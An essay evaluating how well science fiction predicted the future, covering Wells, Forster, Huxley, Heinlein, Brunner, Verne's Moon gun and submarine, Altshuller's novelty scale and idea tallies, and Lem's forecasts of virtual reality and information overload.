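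One of Wells's best social guesses is a small one about telephone manners. Smithsonian magazine's *The Many Futuristic Predictions of H.G. Wells That Came True* reports that people in the utopia of *Men Like Gods* (1923) don't talk on the telephone unless they have arranged it beforehand. They leave messages, which wait until the recipient chooses to hear them. Voicemail is a machine, but seeing an unannounced call as an intrusion is a change in manners, and it took hold only after texting became common.

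### *The World Set Free* and Leo Szilard

Wells's most famous forecast in fiction is the atomic bomb. In *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, atomic bombs cause a war so destructive that the survivors set up a world government. Unlike real atomic bombs, these keep exploding for days, weeks or months. Wells understood the political danger better than he understood the weapon. Smithsonian magazine quotes his remark that a man could carry in a handbag enough energy "to wreck half a city", and that this was changing the problems of policing and internal rule. World government never came, although some people have seen a faint version of it in the international agencies founded after 1945.

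The New York Review of Books credits Wells with correctly predicting, by luck or intuition, that the atom would be split in 1933. This is generous, since John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms in 1932, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't split uranium, the step that mattered for the bomb, until the end of 1938.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* in 1932. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one atom break up further atoms. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and he later said that he knew what the discovery could mean because he had read Wells. He also recalled that he had taken the book as fiction and that it had not made him wonder whether such things could happen. Szilard's account suggests that Wells influenced what he did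 with the discovery but did not prompt it, as a self-fulfilling prediction would have.

### Forster and Huxley imagine life without families

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) contains almost no engineering. Vashti lives alone underground in a small room, where buttons bring her food, music and a bed. She knows several thousand people, nearly all of them through the Machine. When she switches her room back on after three minutes of privacy, a pile of questions is waiting for her. She then gives a ten-minute lecture on Australian music from her armchair, and her audience listens from theirs. When her son Kuno asks her to visit, she replies that she can already see him on a glowing plate, and he complains that what he sees on the plate isn't really her. Parents in this world have no duties after a child's birth, and people have stopped touching each other.

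Harris (2018), in *Judging Science Fiction by its Extrapolations*, calls Vashti essentially a blogger, and anyone who has attended meetings by video will recognise Kuno's complaint. Forster knew about telephones and the cinema but not computers, yet he foresaw video calls, remote lectures, a huge circle of acquaintances and a growing reluctance to meet. He was wrong about where this would lead, since hardly anyone has given up seeing other people altogether, and air travel grew enormously in the same decades as the internet. He also imagined one Machine, run by a single committee, whose breakdown kills everyone who depends on it.

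In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), families no longer exist and "mother" is an obscene word. State hatcheries grow babies in bottles, up to 96 identical ones from a single egg, and condition them for one of five castes. Adults sleep with whomever they like and take a drug called soma when they feel low. *Future Imperfect*, an outline of science fiction's record, compares soma with Valium, LSD and Ritalin, and Huxley's identical embryos with cloning. Reliable contraception has since separated sex from having children, which changed how people live.

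No state breeds castes as the one in Huxley's *Brave New World* does, nobody has carried a human baby to term outside the body, and attempts to teach people facts in their sleep have mostly failed. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley admitted that leaving out nuclear energy was an obvious failure of foresight. The novel is set about six centuries after he wrote it, so a defender could say that it is too early to judge its predictions. That defense would protect the novel from refutation only by making it no prediction at all, and *Future Imperfect* says that such invented societies "must be read as parables not predictions".

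### Heinlein and Brunner on the near future

Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" appeared in May 1941, seven months before the United States entered the war. In the story, an army programme under a Colonel Manning has a radioactive dust weapon ready late in 1944. The Americans use it on Berlin and the war ends. They realise that there is no defence against the dust and that other countries will soon make their own. Reactor treats this as a prediction of the Cold War, because the United States was the only nuclear power for a short time (four years) and knew that the monopoly could not last.

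From there the story departs from history. A Four-Days War kills millions, an international Peace Patrol takes charge of all the dust and the aircraft that could drop it, and Manning finally makes himself dictator of the world. In reality, two armed powers deterred each other in a long standoff. Asimov credited Heinlein with foreseeing this nuclear stalemate, which is only half right. Heinlein saw why neither side could defend itself, but he did not expect them to remain in that position for forty years.

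People began arguing almost at once about how much credit Heinlein deserved. In *Sympathy for the Devil*, Panshin reconstructs a quarrel in late 1945 over whether to put the story in an anthology. The publisher's editor, Edmund Fuller, was amazed by how closely it matched the end of the war. The anthologist, Groff Conklin, thought it had made "a lucky guess or two" and pointed out that the resemblance ends halfway through. Conklin wrote in his introduction that stories about atomic fission proved only that their authors had "read the right science journals". Campbell answered in a preface that the story was prophecy and no accident, because Heinlein knew both engineering and politics.

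Conklin's explanation accounts for the weapon better than for the politics, since the other writers could read the same journals. Berger (1976), in *The Triumph of Prophecy*, found that many pre-Hiroshima stories used nuclear energy in roughly contemporary settings, but that only Heinlein's dealt with nuclear weapons. In 1944 Cleve Cartmill described a bomb accurately enough that security agents visited him, but he set the story on another planet.

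Even after 1945, when everybody knew about the bomb, most writers treated it as a technical puzzle. In George O. Smith's "The Answer" (1947), the United Nations defeats a dictator by sending him letters on paper impregnated with plutonium, which his bureaucrats file away until the pile reaches critical mass and explodes. In a 1950 story by Poul Anderson, the winning weapon destroys only paper, on the theory that dictatorships need more of it. These writers had much more information than Heinlein had in 1940, but they understood the political problem less well.

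John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968) is set in 2010, in a world of seven billion people, who would just about fit on the island of Zanzibar if they stood shoulder to shoulder. The real population passed seven billion in 2011. Brunner's America also has widespread tolerance of homosexuality and marijuana, and frequent mass killings by "muckers", his word for people who suddenly run amok. The often-mentioned resemblance between Barack Obama's name and that of an African president in the book, Obomi, is plainly a coincidence.

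Brunner's population forecast was good but not hard to make. The world's population was about 3.5 billion in 1968 and growing by about 2% a year, which would have produced roughly eight billion by 2010, and demographers already expected growth to slow. The killings also had a precedent, since a gunman had shot dozens of people from a tower in Texas in 1966. Brunner was much less accurate about the social consequences of crowding. In the novel, crowding leads most American states to forbid people with hereditary defects to have children. The world reached his population figure, but birth rates fell mostly because families chose to have fewer children. China restricted births by law from 1980, but mainly by limiting the number of children per family rather than by heredity.

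### Could these four be lucky?

The main objection is that critics pick out prophetic books in hindsight, and Harris makes it from his own experience. When he first read "The Machine Stops" in 1970, it did not seem prophetic, and he thought Forster a genius only when he reread it in the internet age. He suspects that *Brave New World* and *Stand on Zanzibar* were also reactions to their own times that happen to be back in fashion. If history had gone differently, critics would be admiring other stories.

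Crabtree replies that many of the predictions in *Anticipations* are "specific and detailed enough to preclude guesswork and luck". Whether that holds for fiction depends on how many guesses a story makes and how likely each is to come true by luck. Suppose a story contains five unrelated guesses, each with a 20% chance of coming true by luck. All five will come true in about one story in 3,000, so 10,000 stories should include about three that get all five right without any foresight. If each guess has only a 10% chance, the odds fall to 1 in 100,000 and luck becomes a poor explanation. This assumes that the story contains only those five guesses. A long novel with a hundred guesses, at 20% each, will give admirers about twenty lucky hits to list.

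It matters more that the guesses about a machine and its use are connected. Their probabilities can't simply be multiplied, because the guesses aren't independent. But unlike a list of correct predictions, they can show whether the author correctly worked out what people would do with the machine, even if a sceptic attributes the prediction of the machine itself to luck.

On that test, I would keep Forster's "The Machine Stops" as an example. Even if the Machine itself was a lucky guess, the flood of messages, the armchair lectures, the thousands of acquaintances and the reluctance to meet all follow from it, and they all appeared together. The story seemed unremarkable in 1970, but that is weak evidence against it, because nobody had such a machine then and so nobody could have checked. Its ending is still wrong, and because it gives no date, its timing can't be tested.

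"Solution Unsatisfactory" holds up as a prediction until the American monopoly on the weapon begins to end. The story was about the next few years, readers were comparing it with events by 1945, and its political reasoning follows from the properties of the weapon. The Peace Patrol and the dictatorship have to count as failed predictions.

*Brave New World* fails as a forecast. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already predicted its most striking idea, babies grown outside the womb, in *Daedalus* (1924), and the caste system that Huxley built on it has not appeared anywhere. *Stand on Zanzibar* also fails. It contains so many guesses that plenty would come true by luck, and where Brunner connected them, by making crowding the cause of the breeding laws, he was mostly wrong.

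## Jules Verne's machines and the rocket engineers who read him

Jules Verne, the usual example of a writer who foresaw machines, did not predict the Moon rocket, though people often credit him with it. In *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), a club of American gunners shoots three men at the Moon from a cannon. Rockets serve only to adjust the shell's speed. One of the travellers suggests them as a brake for the landing, and in the sequel, *Round the Moon* (1870), he lights them in the hope of dropping onto the Moon, but the shell falls back to Earth.

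### Why a larger gun would not do

Verne extrapolated the gun from existing technology, making every part a larger or stronger version of something that already existed. Barbicane, the club's president, starts from the guns of the American Civil War, which were at most 25 feet long and fired shells at up to 800 yards per second. He calculates that a shell must leave the gun fifteen times as fast, at 12,000 yards per second, to reach the Moon. The usual rule for gun-making would give a nine-foot shell a barrel of 225 feet, but he quadruples that to 900. The 1.6 million pounds of gunpowder he wants would fill more than a third of the barrel, so he switches to 400,000 pounds of guncotton, a stronger explosive that chemists already knew how to make.

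Verne's launch speed of 12,000 yards per second (about 10,970 metres per second) is only about 2% below the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, but the shell has to reach it inside a 900-foot (about 274-metre) barrel. If a shell gains speed steadily along a barrel of length L and leaves at speed v, its acceleration is a = v²/2L, which here is about 22,000 times gravity. The guncotton fills the bottom 180 feet, so the shell has only 720 feet in which to speed up, and the figure rises to about 28,000. Even at the lower figure, a 70-kilogram man would press on the floor with a weight of more than 1,500 tonnes.

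Verne knew that the launch would be dangerous. At a public meeting, a heckler warns Michel Ardan, the Frenchman who has volunteered to go, that the recoil will smash him to pieces. Barbicane's solution is to put three feet of water under a wooden floor, with partitions that burst one after another. This lets the travellers lag three feet behind the shell while it travels 900 feet, which could reduce a steady acceleration by about a third of 1%. The club also tests padding by firing a cat and a squirrel to a height of about a thousand feet. The cat eats the squirrel and survives, but a shell needs less than 1% of the Moon shot's speed to reach that height.

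Making the gun even longer would not have made the idea work. A trained person lying down can bear ten times gravity for a minute or two, and a gun that kept to that limit would need a barrel about 610 kilometres long. The shell would also have to push at full speed through a column of air weighing more than six times as much as the shell itself. Barbicane dismisses the air as an obstacle because the shell will cross the atmosphere in about five seconds. The book's sceptic, Captain Nicholl, predicts that the shell will melt, and he is probably right.

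A rocket avoids these problems because it carries its fuel with it and can go on accelerating for minutes, doing most of the work above the thick air. The speed it gains is Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁), where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at the start and m₁ is its mass once the fuel has gone. Suppose it burns liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometres per second. To gain 11 kilometres per second it needs a logarithm of 2.5, so m₀ must be about twelve times m₁. A rocket that weighs twelve tonnes on the ground ends up weighing one tonne, including its engine and empty tanks. If the engine burns for ten minutes, the average acceleration is a little under twice gravity. (This ignores the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. It also explains why engineers build rockets in stages, which drop off when their fuel runs out.)

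A larger firework would not have worked either. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at perhaps one kilometre per second, and at that speed the starting mass would have to be about 60,000 times the final mass. The solution was a different kind of machine, with liquid fuels that nobody could make in 1865. The theory was within reach, though, since the British mathematician William Moore had worked out the rocket equation in a book on rockets in 1813. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published it in 1903.

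Verne came closer to real spaceflight than the gun suggests. His travellers use the recoil of rockets in empty space, though only as a brake, which shows he understood that a rocket doesn't need air to push against. *The New York Times* got this wrong as late as 1920, when it mocked the American physicist Robert Goddard for proposing to send a rocket to the Moon.

Some of the resemblances that admirers find between the novel and the Apollo flights of 1968 to 1972 are weak evidence of foresight. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts the launch from Florida among Verne's best predictions but calls it "quite accidental". Barbicane wants a place where the Moon passes directly overhead, which in the United States leaves only the southern parts of Texas and Florida. He rejects Texas because its eleven eligible towns would quarrel over the honour. The American military chose Cape Canaveral,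 about 130 miles from Verne's site, largely because missiles could fly out over the ocean from there. The novel and the Apollo flights both had crews of three, but this is simply luck.

Other details show good engineering. Barbicane picks aluminium because a cast-iron shell would weigh 67,440 pounds and an aluminium one only 19,250. For air, the travellers heat potassium chlorate to release oxygen and use caustic potash to absorb the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Submarines and space stations have used similar methods for both tasks. But Verne wrongly thought that the travellers would be weightless only at the point where the pulls of the Earth and the Moon cancel out. They would float for as long as the shell coasted, and this constant floating is probably the most striking thing about living in space.

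### The *Nautilus* and the novelty scale

Verne's submarine is a harder case. Submarines already existed when he published *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* in 1870. The French navy had launched a large one, the *Plongeur*, in 1863, and the American engineer Robert Fulton had named his submarine of 1800 the *Nautilus*. Yet Amnuel, in *Scientific and technical forecasting in futurology and science fiction literature*, says that Verne's *Nautilus* is "a fundamentally new underwater vehicle" rather than a scaled-up version of these boats. He bases this on the high-voltage charge that protects its hull, its electric bullets, and its double hull with beams joining the inner and outer shells.

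The double hull is the best of the three. Altshuller says in *The Power of Fantasy* that a French engineer patented it about thirty years after Verne described it, and gave no more detail than Verne had. But Brunel's *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of its day, already had a double hull, and Verne had crossed the Atlantic on it in 1867. He seems to have applied a known idea from ships to a submarine. That was clever, and as far as Altshuller knew, no submarine builder had done it before. Whether it makes the *Nautilus* a new kind of vehicle depends on how different a vehicle must be to count as one.

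Amnuel and Altshuller devised their novelty scale for questions like this. Altshuller, a Soviet engineer who taught a systematic method of inventing, proposed it in 1982. Novelty, one of its main criteria, has four levels. The last column illustrates them with examples from space travel.

| Level | Definition | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The idea hardly differs from its prototype | A gun somewhat longer than existing ones |
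| 2 | The idea differs considerably from its prototype | A 900-foot gun that fires a furnished cabin |
| 3 | The idea differs from its prototype in kind | A liquid-fuel rocket, compared with a firework |
| 4 | The idea has no prototype | Matter that exists outside space and time, from one of Amnuel's own stories |

On this scale the *Nautilus* is probably a 2 as a submarine. A generous judge could give it a 3, because its electric engines and endless supplies from the sea let people live on board for months without landing. The score depends on what the judge takes as the prototype, and so partly on what the judge knows. Someone who has never heard of the *Great Eastern* will score the double hull higher than someone who has.

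A novelty score also doesn't measure foresight. The rocket that reached the Moon had a prototype in the firework, so one of the great technical changes of the twentieth century scores only 3. A writer can reach level 4 by inventing something impossible. One of Amnuel's stories proposes changing people's fates by moving planets, on the theory that astrology must also work in reverse.

Amnuel uses the scale to compare fiction with futurology, the professional study of the future. He says futurologists mostly stay at levels 1 and 2, very rarely reach 3 and never reach 4, because they can't risk ideas without a prototype. Most ideas in fiction are also at levels 1 and 2, but he thinks its few level 4 ideas let it compete with science in forecasting. His reasoning about method is sound as far as it goes. Extrapolation works only over short periods, and it can't describe something with no past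 to extrapolate from. Futurologists who want to be taken seriously also have good reason to avoid wild guesses.

But Amnuel supports the comparison only with examples from fiction, so he gives no non-fiction to compare them with. Some of the boldest ideas in this field, such as Haldane's artificial wombs and Clarke's communications satellites, came from non-fiction. If Amnuel wouldn't count Haldane and Clarke as futurologists, his rule is true mostly by definition.

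The list has other problems. Of the 35 works that Amnuel considers groundbreaking, he wrote 15 himself. Five more are by Altshuller, who wrote fiction as Genrikh Altov, and two are by Altshuller's wife, Valentina Zhuravleva. Some of the remaining entries are mistaken. Amnuel credits Wells with inventing power stations in 1899, although Edison had opened one in Manhattan in 1882. He also credits Wells with biological weapons because microbes kill the Martians in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), but nobody in the novel uses the microbes as a weapon.

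The most revealing entries in Amnuel's list are for novels about society. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* describes an America in which the nation owns all industry and every citizen gets an equal income, but Amnuel credits it with the shopping mall and a forerunner of the credit card. Alexander Bogdanov's *Red Star* (1908) describes a communist society on Mars, but Amnuel credits it with atomic propulsion. A reader who knew these books only from the list would conclude that Bellamy and Bogdanov were interested mainly in equipment.

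### Altshuller's register and tallies

Altshuller began a register of science fiction ideas in 1964. By his account it grew to cover almost every interesting idea in the genre, in 12 classes, 75 subclasses, 406 groups and 2,360 subgroups. Avoiding hindsight selection requires a full list of this kind, and few critics have attempted one. Altshuller says the register shows when a fictional idea succeeds and when it fails, but his essay gives no success rate.

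He is better known for tallies of three authors: Verne, Wells and Alexander Belyaev, a popular Soviet writer of the 1920s and 1930s. The figures usually quoted are these:

| Author | Ideas | Realised or soon to be | Possible in principle | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verne | 108 | 64 | 34 | 10 |
| Wells | 86 | 57 | 20 | 9 |
| Belyaev | 50 | 21 | 26 | 3 |

Verne's hit rate on these figures is 59%, or 86% if the 34 undecided ideas are left out. Only 10 of his 108 ideas count as wrong, partly because an idea can stay in the "possible in principle" category indefinitely without anybody building it. The first category is loose too, since it includes things that had not happened yet.

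Altshuller chose and judged the ideas himself. He also wrote science fiction and recommended it to engineers as training for the imagination, so he had reasons to want a high score. This doesn't make him dishonest, but the score depends heavily on what counts as an idea. The Moon voyage could be counted as one correct idea (people travel to the Moon), one mistaken idea (a gun sends them there) or a dozen smaller ones that include the aluminium and the air supply. The tallies also don't reflect how hard each idea was to think of.

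They are even less useful for comparing machines with society, because Altshuller was collecting technical ideas. He mentions a West German patent for mining asteroids and says Verne deserves to be named a co-inventor for *The Chase of the Golden Meteor*. That novel is largely a comedy about money and politics. When astronomers discover that a gold meteor will fall to Earth, the price of gold collapses and governments quarrel over who will own it. Altshuller counts the meteor but leaves out the panic, which anyone who brought home an asteroid full of gold would also have to deal with.

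Verne's reputation as a prophet of machines rests on the books that his publisher, Pierre-Jules Hetzel, was willing to print. In about 1863 Verne wrote *Paris in the Twentieth Century*, a novel set in 1960. Its streets are full of cabs with gas engines, business and engineering have driven out literature, and a young poet who can't fit in ends up starving. Hetzel turned it down and told Verne that nobody would believe his prophecy. The novel wasn't published until 1994.

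Even so, the published novels tend to describe a new machine without following its effects on society. Verne usually builds only one of each. Captain Nemo owns the only *Nautilus*, keeps it secret and uses it much as a rich man would use a yacht, so the world above barely changes. Verne did see what a single hostile submarine might do to trade. At the start of the novel, when people still take the *Nautilus* for a sea monster, insurers threaten to raise shipping premiums. But he never asked what would happen if every navy had fifty submarines, which is how they came to matter in 1914.

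### What the rocket pioneers took from fiction

Verne's strongest claim to have shaped the future is his influence on the people who made space flight possible. Tsiolkovsky wrote that Verne had probably given him the idea of calculating the motion of rockets, though he could not remember exactly. Hermann Oberth, who founded German rocketry, read the Moon novels at about eleven, reread them until he almost knew them by heart, and worked out that the launch would kill the passengers. Goddard's inspiration was Wells. He read *The War of the Worlds* at sixteen and told Wells in a 1932 letter how deeply it had impressed him.

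Neither Verne nor Wells had suggested the machine that the rocket pioneers designed. Verne's travelers are shot into space from a gun, as are the cylinders that carry Wells's Martians. The pioneers took the ambition of space travel from fiction but replaced the gun with a rocket. Verne's error was useful to Oberth because it gave him a problem to solve.

Altshuller describes the same thing in other fields. The physicist Yuri Denisyuk said that he began his work on holograms after remembering a story by Ivan Yefremov, "Shadow of the Past". In the story, a cave with a narrow entrance has acted as a giant camera and recorded a scene from the distant past on a resin-covered wall. Denisyuk wondered whether he could make an image without a lens, and his invention was nothing like the cave. Altshuller concludes that even completely wrong ideas can push researchers towards important discoveries.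 If so, an author's influence doesn't show how accurately he predicted the future.

Inventors' memories may also exaggerate the influence of science fiction. In a survey by a committee of the Azerbaijan Writers' Union, 20% of engineers and physicists preferred science fiction to other kinds of literature, compared with 9% of doctors. When the genre is this popular among engineers, many inventors will have read a book containing an idea similar to their own, whether or not it influenced them. Inventors' accounts also leave out the millions of children who read Verne and did not build rockets.

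It is hard to know what would have happened without Verne. Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth each derived the rocket equation independently, which suggests that someone was likely to find it around then. But all three had read Verne or Wells, so fiction was a shared influence. Moore is a better test, since he derived the equation fifteen years before Verne was born, but he was interested in rockets as weapons and didn't propose travelling in one. I suspect that rockets would have come anyway, because armies wanted them, but that fewer talented people would have spent their youth working out how to reach the Moon.

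If Verne helped cause space flight, his prediction was partly self-fulfilling, which makes it weaker evidence of foresight. Imagine two writers with equally good judgement who each describe a hundred inventions. Each invention has a 10% chance of being built even if nobody writes about it. Nobody reads the first writer's books, and about ten of his inventions are built. The second writer is so popular with engineers that the chance rises to 20%, and about twenty of hers are built.

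Verne does deserve some credit, because readers can't build everything a novelist imagines. Wells also sent men to the Moon, in *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), using a sphere coated with a substance that blocks gravity, and no admirer has managed to make that substance. A self-fulfilling prediction shows that the author picked something possible that people wanted, but not that he knew it was coming.

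Customs are easier to copy from fiction than machines are. Barbicane's engineer counts up to forty when he fires the great gun. The countdown to zero is usually traced to Fritz Lang's film *Woman in the Moon* (1929), on which Oberth was technical adviser. Lang used the countdown to build suspense, and rocket engineers adopted it afterwards. It would count as a correct prediction in any tally of the film's predictions, even though Lang wasn't trying to forecast how launches would sound.

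The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction goes further, claiming that science fiction did much to create the public's desire for space exploration, and that without this desire the American government arguably could never have spent so much on it. This may be partly true, but the desire was not very strong. Opinion polls in the 1960s usually found more Americans who thought the government was spending too much on space than too little. Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains the spending better.

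### Who paid and who watched

Most writers missed this rivalry. In Verne's novel, the Gun Club funds the Moon shot by public subscription, raising $5,446,675 from around the world. Spain sends 110 reals, with the excuse that it has railways to finish, and England sends nothing. The American government lends the club a ship and makes Ardan a citizen, but it doesn't run the project. American taxpayers paid about $25 billion for the Apollo programme.

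Eighty years after Verne, writers with far more information had hardly improved on this. Only William Tenn put a government in charge, and in Heinlein's *Rocket Ship Galileo* (1947) the builders are mostly teenage boys. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that the Russian government never appeared, although Tsiolkovsky had done the first solid theoretical work on space travel in Russia. Heinlein's privately built Moon rockets look less wrong now than they did in 1969, because private companies launch most satellites, but governments have paid for every crewed flight to the Moon.

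Verne's guesses about who would want to go to the Moon, and about the politics of going, have aged better than his idea of using a gun to get there. His Gun Club consists of weapon makers left idle by the end of the Civil War, who take up the Moon shot to get back to work. He meant this as satire, but the engineers who designed the Moon rocket had started out on missiles, and their leader, Wernher von Braun, had built the V-2 for the German army. Verne also has Americans longing to plant their flag on the Moon's highest peak, while some people worry that its conquest will upset the balance of power in Europe.

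Verne also expected the launch to be a great public event. In his novel, five million people camp around the gun in Florida, and a telescope in the Rocky Mountains follows the shell. He could not easily have imagined in 1865 that hundreds of millions of people would watch the Moon landing on television at home. Later writers could more easily have foreseen this, but according to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, many stories about the first landing leave out the television audience. The exceptions include Homer Eon Flint's "The Planeteer" (1918), Clarke's *Prelude to Space* (1951) and Raymond F. Jones's "The Moon is Death" (1953).

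Science fiction often predicted both television and the Moon flight, so its failure to foresee a television audience for the flight illustrates how hard it is to predict what two inventions will do together. The missing audience may also be connected with the absence of governments from these stories. A private explorer can come home and tell people what he found, but a government that goes to the Moon to impress the world needs the world to be watching. Even so, some engineers and astronauts within NASA had argued against taking a television camera because it was extra weight.

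## Stanislaw Lem's forecasts of new kinds of technology

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), best known for *Solaris*, tried to work out by argument which new kinds of machine were possible, whereas Verne enlarged machines he could have seen. Lem's main attempt is a long essay, so it is also a test of Amnuel's claim that only fiction reaches the top of the novelty scale.

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem promises to describe whatever he can deduce from what people already knew, "no matter how improbable their actualization". He rarely gives dates, because he had seen how badly experts' forecasts failed. In 1948 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a founder of operational research, expected nuclear weapons to stay in the kiloton range because no target would justify a bigger one. A 1946 book that even Lem had read had already explained the theory of the hydrogen bomb. Around 1955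 people expected industrial fusion power soon, but by the time Lem revised his essay, the estimate had slipped to the 1990s or later.

Lem compares technology to biological evolution rather than giving dates. New machines, like new species, start as clumsy copies of something older. The first car was a coach without its shaft, and the first birds were feathered lizards. New machines and species later develop into specialised forms, as the car did into the bus, the fire engine and the tank.

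The comparison is most useful as an argument about what is possible. If blind evolution could make a brain out of ordinary matter, no law of nature forbids engineers from making something that does the same work. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, considers the central subject of Lem's book to be his call to catch up with nature and then overtake it. The argument from evolution is stronger than extending a trend, because one existing example proves that a thing can exist, though not that anyone will learn to build it or want to.

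Lem did much worse when he used the comparison with biological evolution to predict the fate of a particular machine. He imagined that the air-cushion vehicle would replace the car, as mammals replaced the great reptiles, and that the car's last descendant might be a small petrol lawnmower. Hovercraft never replaced cars on the roads. Lem himself had warned against assuming that current trends would continue in a straight line, an assumption that had led people in the nineteenth century to expect a sky full of balloons.

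Lem also warned against predicting history as if it followed a plot. Suppose someone had told a thinker of the 1930s that by 1960 two hostile camps would each be able to destroy the other. Lem says the thinker would have predicted either total annihilation or total disarmament, without considering that the standoff might continue. Heinlein had made this mistake in "Solution Unsatisfactory".

### Phantomatics

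Lem calls artificial experience that a person can't tell from reality phantomatics. A computer feeds signals to the person's senses and keeps adjusting them to what he does, so that when he turns his head, the view changes too. A film, by contrast, only sends information one way, from the screen to the audience. The phantomatic machine controls his perceptions but not his thoughts, so although it can put him on the deck of Nelson's flagship, it can't make him as brave as Nelson. That would require altering his brain, which Lem treats as a separate technology called cerebromatics.

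The social consequence that interested Lem most was that people could no longer be certain what was real. A customer who seems to get up from the machine and go home may still be inside the program, and any friend who tells him otherwise may be part of it.

Virtual reality is the obvious match for phantomatics. A headset shows a scene that responds to the wearer's movements, the feature that separates phantomatics from cinema. But it works through the eyes and ears rather than directly on the nerves, it does little for touch and nothing for taste, and its wearers know they have it on, so nobody yet lives with the doubt that Lem described. People have still withdrawn from ordinary life to spend a large part of their lives in artificial worlds, but mostly through flat screens rather than the perfect illusion that was supposed to cause this withdrawal.

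### The quarrel with Kołakowski

The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed the book in November 1964, under the title "Information and Utopia". Kolwas (2010), in *Kołakowski i Lem*, sets out his complaints that Lem mixed solid information with fantasy so thoroughly that readers might not be able to tell them apart, thought every real problem had a technical solution, and expected far too much from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Kołakowski joked that real technological dreamers hoped for a telephone that could reach Pruszków, just outside Warsaw, and for razor blades that shaved. He praised much of the book but also called Lem a brilliant ideologist of technocracy, a remark Lem never forgot.

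Lem answered in 1991 with "Thirty Years Later", which Peter Swirski translated for *A Stanislaw Lem Reader*. About half of the essay is extracts from the original book. Lem said that Kołakowski had recently reprinted his review unchanged, and argued that virtual reality was phantomatics under another name. His examples included a simulated helicopter flight to Seattle, realistic enough that passengers might need a real airsickness bag, and a rule at the British firm W Industries that barred employees from driving for half an hour after using a driving simulator.

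Lem also admitted some mistakes. Livingston (1996), in *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back*, notes that Lem conceded that the machines of 1991 could respond to gestures in real time only by drastically simplifying the scene. Conversation was a harder problem. In the 1960s Lem had thought a computer could easily imitate ordinary people, because they mostly say unoriginal things, and that only a genius would be difficult to imitate. He therefore reasoned that someone who suspected he was inside a phantomatic program should look for a genius to talk to. By 1991 Lem thought he had been too optimistic, since no machine could keep up a conversation with anyone.

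Lem may have retracted too much, since chatbots now hold ordinary conversations well enough that people often take them for human. In the same essay he said that chess computers, which could not yet beat the best players, would one day beat everyone. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though many computer scientists already expected such a result by 1991.

Kołakowski replied in a letter that he had never denied that illusions could improve. He had called the perfect illusion a fantasy, and he wrote that nobody had produced one. Nobody could yet have a simulated erotic encounter with the young Greta Garbo without noticing that something was wrong. He also mocked Lem for feeling that the world had not admired him enough.

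Livingston agrees with Lem that a philosopher can show that a forecast is self-contradictory but has no special authority to say what engineers will achieve. But he separates two claims that Lem conflated. The strong claim is that people will one day build a machine whose illusions nobody can detect, and the weak claim is that they will build machines that approximate such an illusion for some sights and sounds. Headsets confirm only the weak claim, while most of what Lem wrote about trust and reality depends on the strong one.

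Livingston even doubts that the strong claim is possible. Suppose a man expects to see a particular scratch on his friend's CD player. A program that simulates a visit to the friend's house has to show the scratch as he remembers it, even if he remembers it wrongly. Fooling him completely would require a full record of his beliefs, which amounts to reading his mind. This objection is good but probably too strong, because people often misremember such details in real life and usually blame their memory rather than conclude that the world is fake.

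Lem later took a more modest view, writing in an article that Majewski quotes that he had "sinned with triumphalism". He compared phantomatics to a new Mercedes and virtual reality to the steam tricycle that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769. The comparison seems about right for the device, and it also shows how little one can infer about timing from a match between a forecast and a later invention. Someone who foresaw the Mercedes in 1769 would have waited well over a century for a practical car.

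### Finding and growing knowledge

Lem also forecast that science would produce more than scientists could read. Science was growing exponentially in the 1960s, and the number of scientists can't keep growing that way. If one person in a thousand is a scientist, and the number of scientists doubles every 15 years while the population stays the same, everybody will be a scientist after 150 years. There would be too much to read well before then. Lem called this danger the megabyte bomb, and thought that a civilisation which failed to deal with it would have to abandon whole fields of research.

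One response Lem described was ariadnology, a discipline for finding a way through stored knowledge. He named it after Ariadne, the princess in Greek myth who gave Theseus a thread to lead him out of the labyrinth. His translator, Joanna Zylinska, describes it as a theory of search engines. Its function is close to theirs, but other people had seen the same need. In 1945, the American engineer Vannevar Bush had proposed a desk that would store a researcher's library and the links between documents. Eugene Garfield's *Science Citation Index*, which let scientists trace who had cited whom, came out around the same time as Lem's book.

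Lem thought of search, which he called ariadnology, mainly as a problem for science, and his idea gave no hint that search would become an advertising business. Search engines did help scientists cope with some of the flood of publications, but far more people use them to find a plumber or settle an argument, and advertisers pay for them. Search companies took much of the advertising money that newspapers had depended on.

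Lem treated information overload more playfully in *The Futurological Congress* (1971). So many scholars attend the congress that nobody has time to read a paper aloud. Instead, the delegates number their arguments and call out the numbers. As the novelist Marek Oramus retells the scene in an interview with Culture.pl, one speaker announces that 4, 6 and 11 lead to 22, and the hero finds in the index that 22 means the end of the world.

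Lem's bolder answer to the flood of information was to grow knowledge as a farmer grows wheat, without scientists doing the work. He took heredity as his model. A fertilised egg contains the information needed to build an animal, though no part of it understands anatomy. That information accumulated through evolution, as organisms varied and some survived. Lem asked whether people could start a similar process with theories, letting them vary and compete until only those that fitted the facts remained. The people using it would get correct predictions without knowing the reasoning behind them.

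Parts of what Lem forecast now exist. In directed evolution, for which Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, chemists mutate the gene for an enzyme, test thousands of variants and repeat the process with the best. They often get a better enzyme before anyone can explain why it works better. Researchers have also used programs to evolve equations that fit measurements. But in each case a person chooses the problem and decides what counts as success, so these methods are closer to plant breeding than to Lem's self-running farm. The American engineer Lawrence Fogel had a similar idea to Lem's and was already evolving simple programs in the early 1960s.

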